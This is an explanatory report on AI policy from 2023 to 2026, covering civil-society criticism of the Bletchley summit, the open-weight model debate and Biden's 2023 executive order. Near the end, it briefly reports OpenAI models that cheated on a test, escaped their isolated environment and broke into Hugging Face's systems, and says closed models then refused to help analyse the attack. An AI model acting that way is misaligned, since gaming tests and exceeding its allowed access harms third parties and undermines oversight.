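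The letter had an unusually broad list of signatories, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also listed the British unions Unite, Unison and Prospect, along with the AFL-CIO and the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. Those members did not individually endorse the letter, and the federations' totals overlap. Two signatories were harder for ministers to dismiss as outsiders because they had led government advisory bodies. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of an advisory board on data ethics until the government quietly disbanded it that September.

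*AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), compiled by the organisers, lists 49 appearances between 30 October and 6 November. The BBC's main evening television news interviewed a Connected by Data spokesperson, and the news agencies AP and AFP covered the campaign. The total overstates how much separate reporting there was, because at least three entries are the same story, which different outlets ran under one headline. About 4,600 people visited the letter's website. Few of the summit's critics got as much attention that week, but the coverage does not show that the letter influenced ministers.

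### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe, a series of public events held from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library, gave critics another platform. Speakers discussed bias, the future of work, the creative industries and election misinformation. Although the government did not organise it, Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, gave the opening speech, and Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, joined a panel on the last day.

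Industry played a large part in the Fringe. Milltown Partners, a communications firm that works with technology companies and investors, ran it. Faculty (2023), an AI company that also attended the summit, called itself a "proud sponsor". *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report on the events, lists 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. It does not identify which of them had paid.

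Faculty and Milltown Partners also sat on the report's editorial team, with Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Responsible AI UK, a research network. The industry connection does not seem to have softened the civil society chapter, which the Ada Lovelace Institute edited. Its contributors wrote that voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit did not make companies put safety first. They asked Parliament for a law giving regulators access to information about AI systems and power to enforce their decisions.

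Connected by Data used the Fringe to try out what the letter asked for. It recruited the People's Panel on AI, 11 people chosen at random from across England, many of whom knew little about AI. Over the week they used AI tools, questioned experts, attended Fringe sessions and debated what they had heard. Connected by Data (2024) reported that the panel took six weeks from design to delivery, with funding from the Mozilla Foundation and two Cambridge research programmes.

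The panel, which met in London while ministers were meeting at Bletchley, made seven recommendations. They included a global governing body with citizens among its members, retraining that employers would help pay for, and a record, like an aircraft's black box, that investigators could open when an AI system went wrong. One member asked the experts whether they should start from what was good for society instead of from the technology. The Fringe's report acknowledged that eleven people cannot speak for a country, but the panel showed that members of the public could form specific views on AI policy within a week.

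### Whether the government shut people out

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of its engagement, ministers attended most of 24 events before the summit. Partners for these events included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. Donelan also held a round table with civil-society groups, and anyone could question her on LinkedIn or Clifford on X. Participants raised bias, job losses and deepfakes, and some warned that complicated rules would favour the largest companies, so ministers had heard most of the letter's points before it appeared.

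Criticism may have widened the consultation. Tech Monitor reported that Donelan's department announced its outreach to civil society after people voiced fears that large technology companies would set the agenda. But the four main events took place between 11 and 25 October, after the government had published the scope, so participants could add detail but had little chance of changing the subject. In its summary, the government thanks businesses, charities and academics but does not mention any trade unions.

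On 31 October, the day after the letter, the UK government published the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of attendees. It has 46 entries under "Academia and civil society", 40 companies and related organisations, 27 foreign governments and seven international bodies. About half of the 46 were universities, national academies or their research centres. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the year's two warnings, were both on the list. So were several of their critics, including the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and two signatories of the letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The list did not include any trade unions, Amnesty International, Liberty or any of the letter's three coordinators.

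The complaint was therefore right about workers, and it was fair to call civil society's involvement "selective and limited". But Kate Bell of the TUC went too far in implying that only "tech bros and politicians" were shaping the future of AI. Companies had a strong presence but made up only a third of the list, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of those companies had their headquarters in the United States.

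Clifford said places were limited because Bletchley Park was small and the meeting was meant to be focused. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported his point about the venue's size, and DIGIT quoted him on the "very tough choices about invitations". Lack of space does not fully explain the absence of unions, since the government found room for Sony, Salesforce and the defence company Helsing.

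### The case for a narrow summit

A month before the letter, the UK government defended its choice of subject for the summit in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing any harm from AI, but said the summit would concentrate on two dangers from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that did not share human intentions. It argued that governments needed to talk to one another urgently because new models were arriving quickly and could reach hostile people in any country.

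Officials wrote that they did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. They thought other forums could deal with these better, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Council of Europe, the Group of Seven and national governments. Sunak said on 26 October that existential risk was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised.

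Dividing the work this way is reasonable because a two-day meeting cannot cover everything, and a pathogen is more likely to cross borders than the effects of a British employer's hiring software. The narrow scope also explains some of the guest list, since a union knows more about dismissal by algorithm than about biological weapons.

But the government's defence that other forums should handle the harms the summit left out holds only if those forums do so. In Britain, officials pointed to work under the March white paper, but Sunak had just promised not to rush to regulate. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group argued that public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

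### A statement from inside the summit

Some of the civil-society guests made a similar case from Bletchley. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) is dated 1 November, the first day of the summit, despite its title. Seven organisations signed it: the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The five individual signatories were Alondra Nelson, Deborah Raji, Marietje Schaake and the researchers Camille Francois and Chinasa Okolo.

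The signatories' demands were much more specific than those in the open letter. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to pass new ones requiring independent tests at every stage of an AI system's development and use. They also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to obtain redress, and regulators to be able to punish companies. They rejected voluntary measures as a substitute, pointing out that cars, aircraft and medicines had become safer under binding rules while innovation continued.

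They also said that researchers at the safety institutes governments were planning should study AI where people use it, not only in laboratories, and should be willing to ask whether a task needs AI at all. They wanted this research to be independent of the industry, because companies should not "mark their own homework". They also said governments should not wait for more research before requiring transparency and testing.

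The 12 argued that a society without the laws and institutions to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones. This may be why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, could sign alongside AI Now. Janet Haven put a similar argument to American senators the following month. The argument is less convincing for dangers that appear only in new models, since a rule on hiring software does little to stop someone from building a pathogen.

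The signatories, whom the government had invited, conceded that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone affected, especially outside rich countries. This supported the outsiders' complaint. The signatories did have some access. On the second day, AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, warned government leaders and company executives about the growing dominance of a few firms, according to *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023).

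### What the campaign changed

No minister or official is known to have credited the letter with an invitation, a meeting or a change of policy. The closest thing to official credit concerns the earlier consultation. The government wrote in its summary of 31 October that the new AI Safety Institute would examine risks "raised across our stakeholder discussions", including bias and disinformation. But Sunak had already promised that the institute would do this on 26 October, four days before the letter.

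The organisers did not claim a concession either. They wrote in Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* that they were pleased to see their arguments in so much of the coverage, and cited Politico's observation that Harris's speech in London echoed civil-society groups' concerns. The following March they described a "ripple effect" on policy discussions, but attributed it to the People's Panel and named no decision that had changed. They still listed getting policymakers to take the panel's recommendations seriously as a challenge.

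Connected by Data had clearer results when it worked directly with a government department. Davies (2026), in *AI Funders Conference*, described a project with the Department for Education, begun in October 2025, in which school classes debated uses of AI and sent in their views. He said the results directly influenced new national safety expectations for AI products in schools, strengthening the prohibitions on tools that manipulate pupils' emotions or pretend to be human. This is the organisation's own account, but it is more specific than anything the organisers claimed for the letter, and the department could write the rules itself.

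Later summits covered more of the signatories' concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute was again on the guest list for Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Fringe returned to London for half a day, and Gina Neff of Cambridge asked there for more citizens and civil-society groups to be included, as MCTD Cambridge's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) reported. The Paris summit of February 2025 made the future of work one of its five themes. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that civil-society groups attended alongside governments and companies, and that dozens of governments and companies promised to make AI open, sustainable and useful to the public. Experts there doubted that these aims would prevail over competing ones. France had its own reasons for a broader agenda, so the change is not evidence that the British letter worked.

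Civil society still seems to have had trouble getting access at the Indian summit in February 2026. For the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* asked organisers to include civil society in designing the agenda and not to relegate it to "last-day slots in off-center rooms". It also asked for help with visas and travel costs.

Connected by Data helped host a symposium on public participation alongside the Indian summit. There, a team building a chatbot for village health workers described visiting them. The designers had expected users to rephrase a question when the chatbot gave no clear answer, but learned that many stopped using it. The open letter's main argument for including the people affected was that they know things developers don't learn until they ask, and this is a small example. By May 2026, Davies and colleagues were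 planning a citizens' track for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due that July.

The complaint about corporate dominance has outlasted the dispute over extinction. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* called for academics to reclaim their place at the summit in Switzerland and for the summits to return to the principles set out at Bletchley.

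## Open-source advocates' appeals to governments

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser, signed the union and civil-society letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023. The next day it published a joint statement defending openly available AI models. On 3 November the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several technology executives appealed to Biden in a separate letter. Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz wanted different things from governments, but both feared that alarm about extinction would lead to rules that no open-weight model could satisfy.

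### Why licensing threatened open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it answers. In 2023 OpenAI kept the weights of its best models on computers it controlled and let customers send in questions. OpenAI could therefore watch for misuse, block a customer or change the model.

According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is changed, used and shared. Users can retrain the model on new data, which takes far less computing power than building one and can remove its safeguards. They can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask. Nobody can recall the model, because even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes its copy, people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on.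 Mistral, a French company, released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to senators that the government license AI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told Congress that year that an independent government body should do so. A regulator could require a licensed company to monitor its users and withdraw a model that proved dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can promise neither, so a law with these requirements would ban open models even if it did not mention them.

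The extinction framing intensified this conflict much more than the present-harms agenda did. If an employer uses a biased hiring tool, a regulator can act against the employer, wherever the tool's weights came from. But if a single misused model could kill millions of people, punishing the user afterwards is no remedy, and the obvious time to intervene is before release.

### Mozilla's joint statement

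Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out on the eve of the Bletchley summit and eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories conceded that malicious people could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They argued that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer, and called the idea that only tight corporate control could prevent "society-scale harm" "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

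Open-source advocates expected openness to let independent researchers study what models do and how they fail, let regulators adopt tools for monitoring large systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the market.

The statement brought together people who disagreed about much else. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who rejected the extinction warning, signed alongside Deborah Raji, Alondra Nelson and Camille François, who a day later signed the civil-society statement from Bletchley. Other signatories of the open-source statement included Arvind Narayanan, Amba Kak of AI Now and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). Auditors like Raji can learn far more from a model whose internals they can examine than from one they can only query, while LeCun's employer, Meta, had a commercial reason to defend openness.

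The signatories could agree partly because they asked for so little. They named no law they wanted or opposed, and acknowledged that they disagreed on how developers should manage and release open models. Mozilla was more specific a week later. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), it complained that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. It opposed licensing but wanted regulation that held companies accountable for harm, along with stronger enforcement of competition law.

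The safety argument relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, where a stranger who finds a bug can report it and users can install the fix. This works less well for model weights, because an attacker can keep the old model after the developer publishes a corrected one. Openness therefore protects better against faults that nobody wants, such as an unnoticed bias, than against people looking for a model without safeguards.

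### The investors' letter to Biden

The investors wrote because of the executive order Biden had signed on 30 October. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who made the same case at Schumer's eighth forum in December, said the order had shown engineers and founders that regulation could come sooner than they expected. According to Press Herald, Casado thought requiring AI companies to report to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He described the people who simply wanted to build things as a "silent majority" that OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for.

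The letter's signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Lütke also tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", a view few of the civil-rights advocates on Mozilla's list would have accepted. The two groups still overlapped. LeCun and Mensch signed both documents, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz signed Mozilla's.

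Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, was still angry the following February, when he told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". This was a strange charge to make about open weights, because the order only asked for a consultation on them, but it made more sense as a prediction of what officials would do afterwards. Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest in how AI competition was regulated, since it led a large investment in Mistral in December 2023.

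### The claim that AI was no longer opaque

The investors told Biden that critics often mentioned the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can follow the logic behind their conclusions. They said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this guaranteed the integrity of open-source models. Andreessen Horowitz repeated the sentence in evidence to the UK Parliament, and Casado gave senators a slightly reworded version.

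The claim was false. People can read the source code of an ordinary program and work out what each line does. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and publishing them does not show why the model gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out, but in 2023 they had made only a small start. Neel Nanda, who leads such research at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was wrong, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

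Nanda's response appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. The website's writers oppose the investors, but the investors' side has conceded the point. Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was untrue. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter and runs an AI start-up, called the sentence "clearly incorrect", said he "hadn't proofread" it, and added that he did not care much about the issue. As far as the website's writers know, neither the firm nor any signatory has told either government about the error. Amodei, whose company Anthropic does a good deal of this research, has since described working out what models are thinking as a task of "overriding importance", which suggests that it was not finished in 2023.

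The error weakens the investors' argument that many people looking at an open model would find its dangers, because looking may not be enough. It does not affect their points about competition and academic research. Outsiders can also find some faults by testing a model without understanding how it works inside.

Andreessen Horowitz submitted its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding an inquiry into the subject. The firm reused much of its American text and warned, as Casado did in the Senate, that overbearing regulation risked "ceding western leadership to China".

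The Communications and Digital Committee came to share some of Andreessen Horowitz's concerns. In February 2024 it concluded that the British government had adopted too narrow a view of AI safety, and it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reported that the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged ministers to avoid policies that would limit open-source development. But the committee had also called witnesses from Hugging Face and Mozilla.ai, a Mozilla company, to discuss open and closed models, so it could have reached these conclusions without Andreessen Horowitz's influence.

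### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

Some governments in the European Union supported the advocates of open models. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, signed Mozilla's statement. So did three people from Mistral: Mensch, his co-founder Charles Gorintin, and Cédric O, an adviser who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

The EU was then finishing its AI Act. The European Commission had designed the law in 2021 to regulate AI according to its use, with strict duties in areas such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy objected. They argued that the risk came from how people used a model, not from the model itself, and proposed that developers follow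 codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

Mistral had lobbied for this position. Mensch said the AI Act should focus on product safety, so that the company selling a medical or hiring tool would be responsible for its safety. The French government hoped Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. Both governments had economic reasons to oppose the rules, whether or not they believed the extinction warning.

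The dispute also divided the signatories of Mozilla's statement, since someone could support open models and still want their developers to have legal duties. AI Now had argued in April 2023 that the Act should cover general-purpose models, because exempting their developers would shift responsibility to the smaller companies that used the models.

Parliament's negotiators refused to leave general-purpose models out of the law, and the two sides compromised on 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to meet some transparency requirements. Developers whose models posed a "systemic risk" would also have to test for serious dangers and reduce them. The law presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Open models were exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they posed a systemic risk. France and its allies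 had softened the rules for most open-weight developers but had not prevented binding rules on models.

Mistral complicated its own case in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its most capable model without publishing the weights. Both moves were legal and made commercial sense, but some members of the European Parliament felt they had made concessions to an independent open-source champion that was ceasing to be one.

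### Section 4.6 of the executive order

Section 4.6 of Biden's order required the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and civil society, and then report to the president on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order used this term for large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control.

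Biden signed the order the day before Mozilla published its statement, so neither that statement nor the investors' letter could have prompted section 4.6. Mozilla welcomed the consultation and thought it would lead to well-informed rules.

NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, put its questions to the public in February 2024. It asked how long open models took to catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release. Some questions were very basic, such as whether weights should count as "widely available" when 10,000 organisations had them or when a million did.

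Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo* reported that CDT and Mozilla had drafted a letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, asking the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models. They had some reason to worry that the Commerce Department would do more than consult. In a footnote to the *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), they cited remarks by Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, who had said in December that his team was working out what to do about large language models. They also cited a report in The Atlantic that the department was considering a new blockade on general-purpose AI programs.

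### The case on misuse

The strongest reason for restricting weights is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. People trick both open and closed models into ignoring their safeguards, but the company can see and block the trick only on a closed model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that "bad actors can potentially repurpose" open-source AI once it is public. Investors later quoted his remark in The Wall Street Journal while complaining about the companies chosen for a government board.

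NTIA considered how an open model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A terrorist could retrain it on specialised data and pass the result to others without the developer's knowledge. But the agency reported that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with these tasks than the internet did. Like Ng, it noted that the laboratory work would still be difficult.

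The agency was uncertain how open models would affect cyberattacks. Hackers could use them to write convincing fraudulent emails or malicious software, and Meta's Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. Defenders could use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers did, and could run them without sending confidential data to another company.

People were already using open models to create sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. These models had far fewer than the 10 billion parameters that NTIA took as the minimum for a dual-use foundation model, so a restriction aimed at the most powerful models would not have covered them. The images are evidence against treating misuse as a speculative worry that belongs to the extinction debate, and people who put present harms first therefore also have a reason to want some limits on open models.

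### What the Commerce Department recommended

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. It based its analysis on "marginal risk", the danger that making weights public adds beyond the danger from closed models and other technology, such as search engines. Under this test, officials could justify restricting a future model only if it also added to the danger from weights that people had already downloaded.

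This test is sensible, since banning a model achieves little if a web search turns up the same information. But each release raises the baseline, so a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of other unsafe models did not make it wise to distribute another.

The agency compared three approaches:

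| Approach | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the release of weights | Terrorists and hostile states would find it harder to build on dangerous models | Safety research would suffer, talent might move abroad, and other countries could release similar models anyway |
| Monitor the risks and prepare to act | Officials could gain expertise while people kept the benefits of openness | Monitoring would cost the government and companies money, and might not reduce the danger |
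| Accept or promote openness | Small companies and universities would face the fewest burdens | The government would be less able to understand or reduce new dangers |

NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It advised the government to support research, define warning signs for each risk, and measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. If a risk passed a set threshold, officials could restrict access to future models. The agency also thought the government should encourage audits of powerful models and require them where appropriate.

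NTIA's press office sounded more enthusiastic in a fact sheet, where it presented the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available (NTIA, 2024).

Open-source advocates had avoided the restrictions they feared, and the evidence that outside comments mattered is better here than usual. NTIA wrote that it had based the report "in large part" on the feedback it received, and that commenters generally agreed with using marginal risk. Still, officials had listed many benefits of open models when they opened the consultation, so they were not hostile to begin with.

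NTIA admitted two serious weaknesses in the recommendation. The government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. And because researchers mostly study models after their release, evidence justifying a restriction might arrive too late to apply one. The agency hoped that closed models would give advance warning, because open models tended to gain similar abilities months or years later. This could work only if someone tested the closed models thoroughly and the government acted before open models caught up.

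### The dispute in 2026

The defence of open models has since become much more of an industry campaign. Twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026, an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, Mistral and Meta were among the first to sign. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

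Google and OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* over the following weekend, and the expanded list of signatories also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories before it closed the letter to new ones. Microsoft's signature shows how much the politics had changed, since its president had supported licensing in 2023. AI Now, CDT and the Algorithmic Justice League, whose leaders had signed Mozilla's statement, are not on the list. The signatories wrote about competition, customers' control and American leadership, and did not mention discrimination or extinction.

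Commercial interests explain some of this enthusiasm. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models would help Nvidia, another signatory, sell more chips. He also noted that the letter did not mention China, though it came after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model. Washington was then debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, which were improving fast and had become very popular.

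Anthropic did not sign. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) described it as the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier. Amodei argued that such models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models.

An incident that month gave both sides an argument. OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test escaped their isolated environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. NTIA's reassuring 2024 findings were about much weaker models, and if anyone published the weights of a model that could do this, its developer could not withdraw it. But these models were OpenAI's own, and the company had been unable to contain them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed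 models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models that it could run itself.

The US government has mostly left American open models alone. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that they were exempt from the Trump administration's new voluntary safety review. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the government had not banned Chinese open-weight models but was restricting them through narrower measures, including bans on government purchases.

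Lawyers are working out what the government could do if it changed its mind. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. American courts might also treat weights as speech, which would be another obstacle to a licensing system. Vagle (2026) considered that question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommended building free-speech protections into any licence from the start.

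## The US Executive Order of 30 October 2023

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 five months after the extinction statement and eight weeks after the civil-rights groups' last letter. The order required developers of very powerful models to report to the government, and it assigned agencies many tasks on discrimination in hiring, housing, policing and public benefits. It did not contain the word "extinction". In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies.

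Biden opened the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) with the harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause or make worse: first fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, then harm to workers and competition, and lastly risks to national security. However, the safety and security tasks were due first, according to an official quoted in Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order* (2023). Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) pointed out in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that those tasks also fill the longest section.

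The executive order defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Tests for racial bias and tests for loss of control therefore both count as red-teaming.

### The duty to report on powerful models

The drafters needed a legal description of a model that could do catastrophic damage. Their term was "dual-use foundation model", and a model had to meet all of these conditions:

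- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learned from the raw material (for example, by predicting the next word) without people labelling it first.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

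The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically, or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model that can do these things meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

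The clause about human control is the closest Biden came to the argument for extinction risk. But "permitting" is ambiguous and could describe either a model that deceives its operators, as Yoshua Bengio feared, or a tool that helps a person hide something from the authorities. An official could carry out the clause without believing that AI might end humanity, because the order lists evasion of human control as one security risk among others.

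Companies developing such models, or showing they intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, this meant the results of any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence events, or copy or spread itself.

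Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so the order used computing power as a provisional test. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second had to report that too. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Harris and Jaikaran cited estimates that no model had yet reached that threshold and that GPT-4 fell just short. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

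Biden could impose this duty without a vote in Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. He used separate emergency powers to order rules that would require cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who rented American computers to train large models.

The order came fairly close to meeting the request by the pause letter's organisers that governments track large pools of computing power. It did not impose the halt to training they wanted, create a licence of the kind Sam Altman had suggested to senators, or give officials a new power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed its tests. Biden asked only for a consultation on open-weight models.

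Biden was stricter about biology. Agencies that funded life-science research had to make recipients buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences. The White House was thus willing to attach conditions to federal grants when it considered a danger serious enough. Civil-rights groups had asked it to use grants in the same way to enforce the AI Bill of Rights.

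### Discrimination and work

In section 7, Biden mostly told officials to enforce existing laws, write guidance or produce reports. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of civil-rights laws where AI was involved, and the heads of federal civil-rights offices had to meet within 90 days. The Labor Department had a year to explain to federal contractors how to avoid discrimination when using AI in hiring. The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems, guidance the Leadership Conference had asked for in June.

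The provisions on public benefits came closest to the AI Bill of Rights. The health department had to plan how states should use automated systems in the programmes it oversaw. The plan had to cover telling recipients about the systems, checking for unjust denials and letting people appeal to a human reviewer.

The order gave the attorney general a year to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, surveillance, crime prediction and forensic work, and to recommend safeguards and limits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the AI Bill of Rights, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, had been one of the hardest problems inside the government.

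Biden wrote that workers needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". The order required the Labor Department to consult unions and publish best practices for employers on job losses, health and safety, and the data that employers collect. Other agencies then had to consider encouraging their use. The department also had to remind employers who monitor workers with software that they must still pay for all hours worked. This reminder could help a warehouse worker with a pay claim, but it restated existing law.

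The order's most direct new duties for private companies concerned security. For discrimination and work, Biden relied on existing laws and the government's own conduct. But the reporting duty at first affected only a handful of developers, while better rules for federal agencies could help anyone who applied for benefits.

### Whether the AI Bill of Rights became binding

In section 10, Biden gave OMB, the White House budget office, 150 days to write guidance setting minimum practices for agencies' uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These would include, "where appropriate", practices derived from the AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework: consulting the public, checking data, reducing discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring it, and offering human review and remedies. Agencies would have to follow the practices OMB chose, but not the five principles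 of the AI Bill of Rights as a whole, which remained non-binding.

National-security systems were exempt. Biden asked for a separate memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, which he signed in October 2024.

The groups' main demands can be compared with the text of the order:

| Demand | Result | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI Bill of Rights binding on every agency | Partly met | Minimum practices drawn partly from it, for uses that affect rights or safety |
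| Apply it to contractors | Partly met | OMB to recommend how the practices should apply to AI that agencies buy |
| Apply it to recipients of federal grants, including local police | Refused | Plans and guidance for state-run benefits, but no general condition on grants |
| No exemption for law enforcement | Partly met | No blanket exemption from the OMB guidance, but only a study of AI in criminal justice |
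| No exemption for national security | Refused | A separate memorandum |
| Agency plans in 90 days and full compliance in a year | Partly met | OMB guidance in 150 days, with no date for full compliance |
| A White House council on AI | Met | A White House AI Council, and another council for agencies' own use of AI |
| Fuller public inventories of agencies' AI | Partly met | More reporting on risks "as appropriate", but no check against the AI Bill of Rights |
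| New regulations to carry out the principles | Partly met | Mostly guidance; regulators "encouraged" to consider rules |
| Data minimisation | Refused | A review of personal data that agencies buy, but no new limit on what they collect |
| Enforcement of existing civil-rights laws (ACLU) | Met | The attorney general to coordinate it |

In their September letter, the groups had ruled out relying "merely" on OMB guidance or the NIST framework. Biden's order came very close to combining the two. By the groups' standard it fell short, though the word "merely" makes this arguable, since Biden also required OMB to make some of the practices compulsory.

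### How the groups judged the order

Most of the groups were pleased anyway. The NAACP (2023) reported that its president attended the signing at the White House. The Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* quotes Cody Venzke of the ACLU praising Biden for using existing civil-rights powers throughout the government. Jayapal and Markey had asked for all five principles of the AI Bill of Rights, but when they thanked Biden they mentioned only "key principles" from it.

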